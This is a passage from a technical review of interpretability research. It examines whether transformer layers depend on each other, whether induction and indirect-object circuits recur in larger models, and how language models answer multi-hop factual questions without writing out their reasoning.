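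In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) separates two tests that correspond roughly to the first two conditions. The first test copies one layer's weights into another layer's place to see whether the two can do the same job. The second exchanges the layers, so both still run but in a different order. Garcia measured the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is 0 if the predictions stay the same.

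In Llama 3.1 8B, copying a layer over its neighbour usually made little difference, with a divergence below 0.05 for 27 of the 31 neighbouring pairs. In Qwen3-8B, the divergence was at least 0.10 for every pair, but exchanging layers changed the predictions much less than copying did. Neighbouring layers in Llama therefore seem to have largely similar roles, while those in Qwen differ more but often don't need a strict order. In this respect, the Qwen layers are like the ones that respond separately to "Yesterday" and "keys".

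Garcia goes further and argues that if two layers can be exchanged cheaply, each must be nearly independent of the other. This doesn't follow. In the notation of the earlier section on composition, running layer $i$ and then layer $j$ adds $g_i(h) + g_j(h) + d_{ij}(h)$ to the stream, while the opposite order adds $g_i(h) + g_j(h) + d_{ji}(h)$. The difference between the two is:

$$d_{ij}(h) - d_{ji}(h)$$

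A swap measures only this difference, so it may have no effect even when both dependences are large. In the earlier refinement example, $d_{ij}$ and $d_{ji}$ are both −1, so the difference is 0. A swap that has little effect is evidence against a fixed order, but the layers may still be refining each other's results.

Results from skipping layers hint that layers are not fully independent. In GPT-2 Medium, Garcia found that removing one layer raised perplexity by 5.1% and removing another raised it by 5.4%. If these effects multiplied, removing both would raise it by about 10.8%, but the increase was 11.8%. Removing a third layer as well brought the increase to 22.3%, compared with about 18% expected from the separate effects. The layers may partly compensate for each other, or each removal may make the residual stream less suitable for the remaining layers.

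Testing the overall order of layers requires moving them across the whole model. *When Does Depth Help?* reports such an experiment on transformers that make predictions from tabular data. Across 60 datasets, average accuracy fell from 80.6% to 65.0% when the layers ran in a shuffled order and to 68.2% when they ran in reverse. The learned order was better than the shuffled one on 58 of the datasets, so order clearly mattered in these models. But both changes also moved the first and last layers, which are the most sensitive to position in language models. Swapping only whole blocks of middle layers would show whether the middle stages also need a fixed order.

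## Whether small-model circuits recur in larger models

Moving whole layers around is a coarse test. Research on small models leads to more specific predictions, such as that a model that continues repeated text contains a previous-token head feeding an induction head. Researchers can look for this circuit in larger models, but "the same circuit" can mean several things. The table uses induction to illustrate four meanings, ordered from the weakest claim to the strongest.

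| What recurs | Example | What could still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The larger model predicts B after A B … A | It may use other components |
| Kind of head | Some heads attend to the token after the earlier A and copy it | They may find that token in another way |
| Connections | Previous-token heads supply the keys of these heads | Other routes may do most of the work |
| Share of the behaviour explained | The circuit accounts for as much of the behaviour as in the small model | The number and location of the heads |

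Correct predictions on repeated text show only that a larger model shares the small model's behaviour. Researchers can identify the kind of head from attention patterns and ablations, but to show that the connections between heads recur, they have to test those connections directly. To compare how much a circuit explains in each model, they have to measure what the model can still do when everything outside the circuit is removed.

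### Induction heads in 34 models

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. The paper covered 34 models. The small ones had one to six layers, some without MLPs, and the largest had 40 layers and about 13 billion parameters.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period.

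To test whether the heads caused the improvement, the team removed individual heads from the small models. In those without MLPs, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. The team had no ablations for its full-scale models, and rated its evidence accordingly:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
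| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Another experiment changed the architecture so that each key could include the key from the previous position:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ keeps the weight between 0 and 1. In the example about Mira Voss, the key at "Voss" can now include information about "Mira" without a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models developed the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models developed it earlier than ordinary two-layer models do. This is good evidence that a shifted key is what small models need from their first layer, but the detailed results cover only models with one or two layers.

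In the 13-billion-parameter model, some heads that passed the induction test on random text also did something more abstract. One attended to the matching word in another language when the text contained a translation. Its copying score was 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied text literally, and the team guessed that later layers had to process its output further. The same kind of head can therefore recur in a larger model with a partly different role.

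These findings do not establish that the connections recur in larger models, because the team identified induction heads by their behaviour. MLPs made the weights too hard to analyse. The team also found evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 use stored positions and Q-composition instead of the K-composition that Elhage and colleagues traced in a two-layer model.

The strongest sign of continuity across model sizes was that a two-layer model and the largest model ended up with nearly the same in-context learning score. But the score only compares tokens 50 and 500, so it misses the first ten tokens, where the larger models gained most of their advantage.

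Later ablations challenge the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared them with function-vector heads, which encode the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate, and found that function-vector heads drive in-context learning. The two sets of heads overlapped little, although function-vector heads also had fairly high induction scores. Part of the disagreement may arise because Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by loss over a text, not by success on tasks defined by examples.

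### Removing induction heads from larger models

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu removed induction heads from models of up to 7 billion parameters. The largest, OLMoE, is a mixture-of-experts model. It sends each token through only 8 of the 64 small MLPs in a layer, so it uses about 1 billion parameters per token. The test consisted of 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each sequence contained a random pair A B and ended with a second A, and the model had to predict B.

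| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style, 124M | 6 | 16.1% | 0.85% | 10.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 2 | 4.7% | 0.05% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 11 | 3.7% | 0.0% | – |
| Pythia-1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

The random heads come from the same layers as the selected ones. There are no such controls for the two smaller Pythia models.

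Xu concludes that a circuit of three to six induction heads is causally necessary in every model from 51 million parameters up to OLMoE, but the results support a looser claim. Xu tested the 51-million-parameter model on retrieving a code word instead of on induction, because the model was too small for the induction test to be informative. In Pythia-410M, removing three heads left accuracy at 0.85%, and accuracy reached zero only when eleven were removed.

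The larger models also rarely succeeded on this test. OLMo 1B was right on 20 of the 2,000 sequences before ablation, 1 after the selected heads were ablated, and 44 after the random ablation. The selected heads mattered for those few successes, but because the model failed 99% of the time even before ablation, the test gives little information about how it normally does induction.

The OLMoE control is another weakness, because removing random heads eliminated 3.5 of the 4.8 percentage points. This may have been an unlucky draw, since accuracy ranged from 3.9% to 15.6% across eight draws when Xu later removed larger random sets from the same model. A test on ordinary web text was more convincing. At positions where the next token had already occurred in the text, removing the four induction heads reduced OLMoE's accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing random heads.

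Together, the ablations are fairly good evidence that the same kind of head recurs and matters in models with about a billion active parameters. The evidence for the connections between heads is weaker. Removing eight or nine previous-token heads reduced induction accuracy to zero in Pythia-1B and OLMo 1B and to 0.3% in OLMoE. But in OLMo and OLMoE, some of these heads were also in the induction set, so removing them would have hurt induction directly.

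The random controls for this experiment also match those in the table above to two decimal places, even though the previous-token sets are larger and include heads in other layers. Xu probably reused the earlier controls, which would not measure the damage from removing eight or nine random heads.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides better evidence for the connections in Pythia models. It found K-composition and a shared core of connections in these models, although the core alone did not reproduce all of the behaviour.

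### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The three-name task from the section on small trained models is a simplified form of indirect object identification. In the full task, a model is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a ball to" and has to complete it with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, does the task. Using path patching, they worked backwards from the output and found 26 heads involved in the task, which they grouped into seven classes.

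| Class | Where it acts | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | Copies information about the first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and signals its position |
| Induction | Second "John" | Attends to "went" and gives a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | Final "to" | Passes the signal to the queries of the name movers |
| Name mover | Final "to" | Attends to "Mary" and copies it |
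| Negative name mover | Final "to" | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Final "to" | Copies "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

Previous-token and induction heads are connected in this circuit as they are in two-layer models, but the circuit uses the induction heads' output to give later heads the position of the first "John", not to predict "went". The same connection can therefore contribute to a new behaviour.

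When Wang and colleagues replaced all other heads with their averages, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", measured as a logit difference. This figure overstates how complete the explanation is. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. In the worst case, the circuit and the model differed by 87% of the original preference, so the full model must contain important parts that the circuit lacks.

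Redundancy explains some of this. When the researchers removed all the name movers, the backup heads took over, so the logit difference fell by only 5%. The circuit also doesn't account for the MLPs. It leaves them running normally, and the model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, a small set of heads again had most of the direct effect on the output. But some of these heads attended to neither name, so their behaviour was more complicated than that of the name movers in GPT-2 small.

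### The same task in three larger models

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested indirect object identification in Pythia-1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Each model gave the right name a higher score than the repeated one on nearly every prompt. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns and replaced the heads' outputs with averages. For example, the "name-mover" set contained the five heads whose attention at the end of the sentence most favoured the right name, and the "S-inhibition" set contained heads that favoured the repeated name.

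The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The random rows show the mean and standard deviation over ten draws from the same layers.

| Heads removed | Pythia-1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Random, for name-mover | +2.7 ± 4.0 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | −0.5 ± 5.1 |
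| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Random, for S-inhibition | −4.4 ± 7.3 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | −10.6 ± 13.5 |

All three models show the behaviour and have heads with the expected attention patterns, but the set of heads with the largest effect is different in each. It is the previous-token heads in Pythia, the S-inhibition heads in OLMo and the name movers in OLMoE.

The Pythia result probably doesn't reflect general damage from removing early heads, because removing the same heads did not reduce the model's accuracy on a task about which of two years is later. The result also differs from the GPT-2 small circuit, where the previous-token heads work through induction heads, because removing Pythia's induction heads lowered performance by only one point.

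Accuracy can be misleading here because the model's top prediction may be neither name, as happened on about 41% of prompts in OLMoE. OLMoE already preferred the right name to the repeated one on 99.6% of prompts, so the 26-point gain in accuracy after removing previous-token heads must come almost entirely from the model predicting other words less often. Removing its S-inhibition heads barely changed accuracy but reduced the logit difference between the names from 3.95 to 0.95, so these heads still help OLMoE distinguish the names, as they do in GPT-2 small.

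Xu describes the name movers in Pythia as correlated with the task but not causal, because removing them does no harm. GPT-2 small's name movers would look similar on this test, since removing all of them has little effect while the backup heads are present. Pythia's name movers also seem to matter when the S-inhibition heads are missing. Removing both sets lowered performance by 53 points, 20 more than removing the S-inhibition heads alone, and the model then favored the repeated name. The differences between models may therefore reflect which routes have backups as well as which routes exist.

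Attention patterns were more clearly misleading in another of the study's tasks, which used prompts such as "Mary lives in Rome. John lives in Paris. Mary lives in". Xu selected the five heads in Pythia-1B whose attention from the end of the prompt best picked out the right city, but removing them raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token of the prompt, and their weaker attention to the city had little to do with their main role.

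The study covers four tasks in three models and concludes that no two of the twelve combinations have the same main kind of head with a comparable effect. This overstates the variety, because on the task about cities, removing previous-token heads had the largest effect in both OLMo (32 points) and OLMoE (38 points).

The study also states that GPT-2 small cannot identify indirect objects, based on a 124-million-parameter model that preferred the right name on only 57% of prompts. Wang and colleagues measured 99.3% for GPT-2 small, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80%. Xu probably tested the GPT-2-style model from *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, a separate reproduction trained on different data. If so, one model could identify indirect objects and another of the same size and similar design largely could not.

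### One circuit across sizes and training runs

Comparisons within a model family remove many of these differences. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Name movers appeared after about 2 to 8 billion training tokens at every size, around the time the models learned to identify indirect objects. The heads performing a given function sometimes changed later in training, but the overall procedure stayed the same and tended to be similar across sizes.

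Copy-suppression heads lower the score of a name that the model is already likely to predict. In GPT-2 small they work against the right answer, but in Pythia they mostly lower the score of the repeated name, which helps the model answer correctly.

Tigges and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of each model's performance. The share of behaviour explained therefore could not vary much between models, but the number of components needed to reach it grew with model size. So a small circuit copied unchanged into a larger model would probably explain less of that model's behaviour.

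*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) separates what heads do and how they connect from where they are and when they form. Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds for each. In nearly all of these runs, such heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's attention. The layer in which the head appeared was much less consistent. Trott measured only attention, so the results are evidence that the models share a kind of head, but not that they share a circuit.

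Induction heads can be stable once they have formed. Xu found that the same five heads in the 124-million-parameter model passed the induction threshold before and after its training switched from one collection of web text to another. In a 14-million-parameter model, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that changing the training data made some induction heads stronger or weaker but did not change their role.

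Retraining a model can change which layers contain the heads it relies on for a task. Xu trained the 51-million-parameter model six times with different seeds. On the code-word task, one run relied on four first-layer heads, while the heads selected in the other five were all in the last three layers. First-layer heads cannot use the output of other heads, so the run that relied on them can find the code word without composition between heads. The late heads in the other runs could depend on earlier ones, but Xu did not test those connections.

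In one of the other runs, removing its four selected heads reduced accuracy from 53% to 27%. Removing the first-layer heads with the same numbers as those in the first run reduced it to 25%. Xu takes this as evidence that both runs share these heads. But Trott points out that a head's number within a layer is arbitrary, and Xu's random control removed only heads from the last two layers. Removing other first-layer heads from the same run would show whether those four matter more than the rest.

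### Why circuits might carry over

The best argument that small-model circuits recur in larger models is that models of all sizes have the same architecture and much of the same training pressure. In a model of any depth, a head can attend to a token based on the token before it only if an earlier layer has copied information about that previous token to the later position. Names and phrases often repeat in text, so almost any language model makes better predictions if it learns to continue them.

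This explains why induction and previous-token heads appear at similar points in training across models of many sizes. Olsson and colleagues add that if the mechanism changed between small and large models, some measurement should show at what size, and none of theirs did.

But the argument predicts some results better than others. It implies that induction heads need an earlier layer but doesn't determine whether they use K-composition or Q-composition. It predicts even less about indirect object identification, because a model can detect a repeated name and use that information in several ways. Consistent with this, models agree more on induction than on indirect object identification.

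### Why they might not

MLPs are the most basic reason to doubt that small-model circuits recur in larger models. In a two-layer attention-only model, researchers can account for every route between the heads. In larger models, MLPs may change one head's output before another head reads it, or do most of the task themselves. Tigges and colleagues followed four tasks, and the models relied mainly on MLPs for two of them, choosing pronouns and matching verbs to subjects. A circuit made of attention heads would explain little of either task.

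Larger models also have room for more alternative circuits. Olsson and colleagues thought the most compelling objection to their argument was that large models might form other kinds of composed heads at the same time as induction heads. Together, these could contribute more to in-context learning than induction does, and the timing would look the same. When a model has several routes to the same output, ablating a recurring circuit can also make it look unimportant, as the name movers in GPT-2 small show.

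The choice of tasks probably makes transfer look more common than it is. Wang and colleagues chose indirect object identification partly because people can describe a simple procedure for it. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even their smaller models could learn, and all but the smallest model performed about equally well. Training puts little pressure on a larger model to develop a new method for a task that a small one already does well. Finding similar circuits on such tasks is therefore weak evidence about abilities that only larger models have, since small models have no circuits for those abilities to compare.

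## Multi-hop questions in pretrained models

Induction and indirect object identification mostly involve finding and copying tokens from the prompt. Answering a factual question, by contrast, may require an intermediate result that the prompt doesn't contain. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" without writing out its reasoning, a model could recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call Texas the bridge entity and each recalled fact a hop.

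To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model may find Texas in its earlier layers and use it in later layers to find Austin. It may instead have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin, which often appear in the same texts. It could also use both routes at once and add their contributions.

All three accounts predict the right answer. They make different predictions about what happens if researchers change the bridge inside the model.

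| Account | Texas removed | Texas replaced with California |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps | Austin loses its support | Sacramento |
| Direct association | Austin | Austin |
| Both routes | Austin, with less support | Depends on which route is stronger |

### Swapping Texas for California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried both changes on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a replacement for the model's MLPs, made of 30 million features that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and then traced which features contributed to which others and to the answer. In the graph this produced, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, "capital" features activated features that promote the names of capitals, and the two routes together promoted "Austin".

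The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested the graph by intervening on Claude itself. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the features that promote capitals, and Claude named other state capitals instead of Austin. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the features that promote capitals and left the "Texas" features largely unchanged.

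For the swap, the team found the "California" features that were active when the sentence mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas. When they inhibited "Texas" and activated "California" in the original sentence, the model answered "Sacramento". Some replacements that were not US states had to be activated more strongly to change the answer.

The swap is strong evidence that the model uses the state to find the capital, because a purely direct association would still have produced "Austin". But Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the two-step route coexists with a direct "shortcut", and these interventions do not show how much each contributes. The team inhibited each feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which does more than remove it. If, for example, the Texas route adds 6 to the logit of "Austin" and the direct route adds 3, setting the Texas features to zero would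 leave 3. Setting them to −2 times their normal value would give −12 + 3 = −9, which would make the direct route seem absent.

*ADAG* (2026) reports a model's predictions for a similar question after changing one group of features at a time. For most groups, the probability of "Austin" stayed at about 88% or more. Changing a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered it to 53%, with "Oklahoma" at 22%. The remaining 53% could come from a direct route or from Texas features outside the group. When a group labelled "capital city first token" was changed, the model answered "Texas" with 93% probability, as if it had completed the first step but not the second.

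The graphs of Lindsey and colleagues also hold attention patterns fixed at their values in the original model, so they cannot show Q- or K-composition. The team says the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and presents its examples as successes. The Dallas case therefore shows that a large production model can combine two facts in sequence, but not how often it does so.

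### Questions without a memorised answer

To estimate how often models combine facts, researchers need questions that models cannot answer by direct association. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* introduces SOCRATES, a test set that excludes questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training. This would rule out a question linking Dallas to Austin. The test set also excludes questions whose answers a model could guess from part of the question.

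In one test of how well models combine facts they know, the best models scored 80% when the bridge (the intermediate answer that links the facts) was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. Models can therefore combine facts without having memorised the answer, but their success depends heavily on the kind of bridge.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) uses a stricter method by training existing models, including Llama 3 8B, on invented facts. No earlier text could have linked the first entity to the last, so reliably correct answers would be clear evidence that the model combined the facts internally.

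### Finding the bridge too late

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early explanation for failures on multi-hop questions. A model may find the bridge correctly, but only after the layers that could look up the second fact have run. For example, if layers 10 to 15 store state capitals and "Texas" reaches the end of the question at layer 20, the model cannot go back to look up Austin.

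Back-patching copies an activation from a later layer into an earlier one and runs the layers in between again. This improved performance on multi-hop questions, which suggests that in some cases the model had the necessary facts but not in an order it could use.

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest instead that back-patching helps because it makes the final answer easier to recall in early layers, whether or not the bridge arrived too late. Their own experiments cast doubt on whether models find the bridge before the answer.

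### Answers that become readable before bridges

Liu and colleagues studied GPT-J-6B, an older open model with 28 layers, and Llama 3 8B, which has 32. They used questions with two to four hops from the MQuAKE benchmark. The main analysis included only questions that the model answered correctly both as a whole and fact by fact, which left 408 for GPT-J and 1,214 for Llama.

To read the intermediate layers, they used Patchscopes, a method that takes the vector at one position and layer and inserts it into another prompt in place of a placeholder. That prompt lists names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", so the model tends to continue by describing whatever the inserted vector represents. If the continuation mentioned Texas, they counted Texas as readable at that layer.

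The researchers repeated this three times per question and recorded the earliest layer at which each entity appeared. They looked at the last token of the subject, such as "Dallas", and at the last token of the question. If the model resolves the hops strictly in order, the first bridge should become readable at the subject before the final answer does at the end of the question. The table gives the average earliest layers.

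| Model | Hops | First bridge, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token | First bridge, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 | 7.81 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 | 9.91 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 | 13.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 11.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 17.75 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 19.43 |

Liu and colleagues call it a layer-order inversion when the final answer becomes readable before the bridge. The averages show an inversion only for Llama's four-hop questions when the comparison uses the first bridge at the subject. At the last token, the answer became readable before the first bridge in every row except GPT-J's two-hop questions. However, a sequential computation doesn't require the bridge to be readable at the last token, since later heads can use it at the subject.

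Among the Llama questions where both entities became readable, the answer did so before the first bridge in 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop cases. The paper says that two-hop questions show no inversion, but this is true only of the averages.

To explain these results, Liu and colleagues propose that early MLPs recall many facts that might be relevant, and later attention layers extract the answer from them. Recall happens at several positions at once, so at the end of the question the model may already recall a likely answer from the context while it is still working out the bridge at the subject. They compare this early recall to intuition, and describe the hop-by-hop order as the most probable of several routes to the answer.

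They also used activation patching to test whether early recall affects the answer. They replaced activations with values from a run with noise added to the subject's embedding, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, patching early layers at the last few tokens had a larger effect than patching at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama, patching at the last few tokens had a much smaller effect than patching at the subject.

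These results are hard to reconcile. Llama is the only model whose averages show an inversion, but its answers depend little on early activity at the end of the question. GPT-J's answers depend more on this activity, and its averages follow the expected order. The causal test therefore gives some evidence for a direct route in GPT-J, but it doesn't show that the inversions in Llama reflect the route that produces the answer.

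### What the order can and cannot show

Some early readings may be due to chance, because the earliest layer at which a name appears depends partly on how often the model produces that name regardless of the question. If a common country appears in 5% of random continuations, it has a 54% chance of appearing at least once in three attempts at each of five layers. A name that appears in 0.1% of continuations has only a 1.5% chance.

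Liu and colleagues address this problem by filtering out the continuations least similar to the question. The inversion in Llama's four-hop averages remains after filtering, but a common country that fits the question could also pass the filter. Checking how often each answer appears for unrelated questions would give a baseline.

Even a genuine inversion has several explanations. If "Austin" is present before "Texas" is anywhere in the model, that early "Austin" cannot have come from "Texas". But "Texas" may already be present in a form that Patchscopes cannot decode, which may also be why Khandelwal and Pavlick did not find film directors' names with the logit lens.

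The model might also reach the answer twice, first as a weak early guess and then through a two-step computation that determines the output. This is plausible because the answer became much easier to read at the last token in deep layers. Inversions are therefore evidence against the strict claim that every bridge becomes readable before the entities that follow it, but they do not refute sequential computation.

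Even if the bridge entity becomes readable before the answer, the model may not have used it to compute the answer, because two independent routes can take different numbers of layers. A better test would be to swap the bridge in questions where the answer becomes readable first. If "Austin" is readable before "Texas", but replacing "Texas" with "California" still changes the answer to "Sacramento", the final answer depends on the bridge.

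### Why knowing both facts may not be enough

Models often fail to combine facts they can recall separately. Counts reported by Liu and colleagues imply that when Llama 3 8B could recall each fact a question required, it answered 59% of two-hop questions correctly and 41% of those with three or four hops. For GPT-J, the figures were 44% for two hops, 27% for three and 19% for four.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked for the cause in an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch. The model trained on all 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities and 200 relations, and on 273,600 two-hop questions. Five percent of the facts never appeared in a two-hop question. In the table, these facts are labelled isolated and the others practised. The looped model is a variant discussed below.

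| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | Near 0% | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near 0% | 84% |

The test questions combined facts in new ways, so the standard model had learned to join facts, but only when its training had used the second fact as a second hop. More training didn't remove this limit, even after 3.5 million steps.

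The explanation depends on where the model looks up each fact. In the Dallas example, the lower layers can look up "the capital of Texas" on their own because "Texas" is in the prompt, and the upper layers only have to turn the result into an output. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas", the lower layers first have to find Texas, so the upper layers have to look up its capital. If training never required the upper layers to do this, they may not store that fact, even though the lower layers do.

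To test this, the researchers blocked attention between particular tokens in layers 6 to 8. For single facts, stopping the relation from attending to the entity made little difference. For two-hop questions, stopping the second relation from attending to the position that held the bridge reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Blocking the same connections in the lower layers reversed this pattern. This is good evidence that the first hop happens in the lower layers and the second in the upper ones.

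The bridge vector was also replaced with one for the same entity taken from a different fact. Early in training, the model usually failed after this replacement, but it succeeded more often as its accuracy on new combinations improved. The upper layers had learned to use the bridge itself instead of memorising the context it came from.

When the model had memorised the two-hop training questions but could not yet answer new combinations, the logit lens showed the final answer in an earlier layer than the one where the bridge entity clearly formed. An early answer can therefore be a sign of a direct association between question and answer. By the time the model could answer new combinations, the bridge entity appeared first.

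The looped model uses the same weights for its lower four and upper four layers, so any fact the lower layers learn is also available to the upper ones. This raised accuracy from near zero to 97% when only the second fact was isolated, and to 84% when both were. An appendix gives only about 60% when both were isolated, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. On natural-language facts from Wikidata, looped models reached 74–79% when only the second fact was isolated and 62–66% when both were.

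Zhang and colleagues established their explanation, which they call complete, only for one small model whose training data was unusually rich in two-hop examples. The data had about seven two-hop examples for every practised fact, while they cite a figure of about 0.5 for a real multi-hop dataset. Pretrained models also have more layers and are trained on the same facts in many contexts.

The explanation fits some of the evidence from pretrained models. Back-patching takes a bridge entity that was resolved in late layers and moves it to earlier layers, which may store the second fact. The gap between countries and years in SOCRATES could arise because texts often require looking up a fact about a country, such as its capital, but rarely require this for a year. Neither result tests the explanation directly.

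### Two hops with the facts in the prompt

Putting the facts in the prompt is another way to separate missing knowledge from a failure to combine facts. A later study in the *Physics of Language Models* series used this approach with models of up to 8 billion parameters, most of them trained on a trillion tokens. Three statements in the prompt gave people's birth years, and three more each said that another person was born in the same year as one of those people. The model had to give the birth year of someone whose year the prompt stated only indirectly.

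Guessing among the three years gives 33% accuracy. Transformers with 8 billion parameters reached only about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. No other model reliably did better than chance.

These transformers had 32 layers, while the construction in the section on tasks that need layers in sequence needs only three to make two hops. The models therefore probably failed because they had not learned the procedure in training, not because they had too few layers. The study tested them before any fine-tuning and recommends including examples of such reasoning early in pretraining.

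### How many hops newer models manage

More recent models can answer questions with many more hops. Informal tests in 2026 compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 newly written prompts. The models were told to answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens.

One group of questions asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor, and the questions differ in how they identify the city.

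| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The last national capital downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but through Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 20 or 50 attempts at a single question. When at least one fact is fairly obscure, Astra manages four or five hops and Sol manages two or three, by a rough estimate from the whole set. This estimate is uncertain because the set was small and the hop counts may be off by one.

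Because of methods such as pointer doubling, a hop count does not translate directly into a number of layers. A model may also have memorised a link between Belgrade and the inventor, which would remove a step.

Failures are also hard to interpret. If a model recalls each fact correctly 85% of the time, it will get a five-hop chain right only about 44% of the time, however many layers it has. But recall errors don't easily explain the last row of the table, because Astra can almost certainly recall where Einstein was born, yet adding that step reduced its accuracy from 62% to 20%. The drop is consistent with a limit on how many lookups the model can make in sequence, although the longer wording may also have made the question harder.

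Astra reportedly has a looped design. This could help it for the same reason as in Zhang and colleagues' model, where a second pass gives the model another chance to look up facts stored in early layers. Astra's scores would then depend on both how many layers it has and how many times it applies them. Comparing looped and standard models trained on the same data would help separate the effect of looping from that of better knowledge.

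## How much pretrained models build on earlier layers

Multi-hop questions test whether a model combines particular facts. Researchers have also measured how much whole layers depend on each other, without looking for a specific circuit. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, conclude that layers in the second half of large models mostly adjust the next-token prediction and do not build on each other. This seems to conflict with the earlier results of Kim and Lim, who found that dependence between neighbouring layers grew during training and that removing it made predictions worse.

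### Skipping layers in Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues ran most of their tests on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, using 10 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. They ran each problem once normally and once without a chosen layer $s$, then compared what each later layer $l$ wrote in the two runs. If $h_l$ is the stream entering layer $l$ in the normal run and $\bar h_l$ is the stream without layer $s$, the measure is:

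$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l) - (\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert}$$

For example, if layer 30 normally adds $(3, 4)$ but adds $(3, 1)$ when the model skips layer 10, the difference has length 3 and the normal output has length 5, so the score is 0.6. For neighbouring layers, the score equals Kim and Lim's scaled $d_{ij}$. For layers further apart, it also includes changes that pass through the layers in between.

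The researchers took the largest score across tokens and problems because a model might need some late layers only rarely. A low maximum is more convincing than a low average, though a rare computation might still not occur in ten similar problems.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model greatly changed the outputs of later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed those outputs much less but affected the model's predictions about as much. The late layers therefore seem to contribute to the answer largely in parallel.

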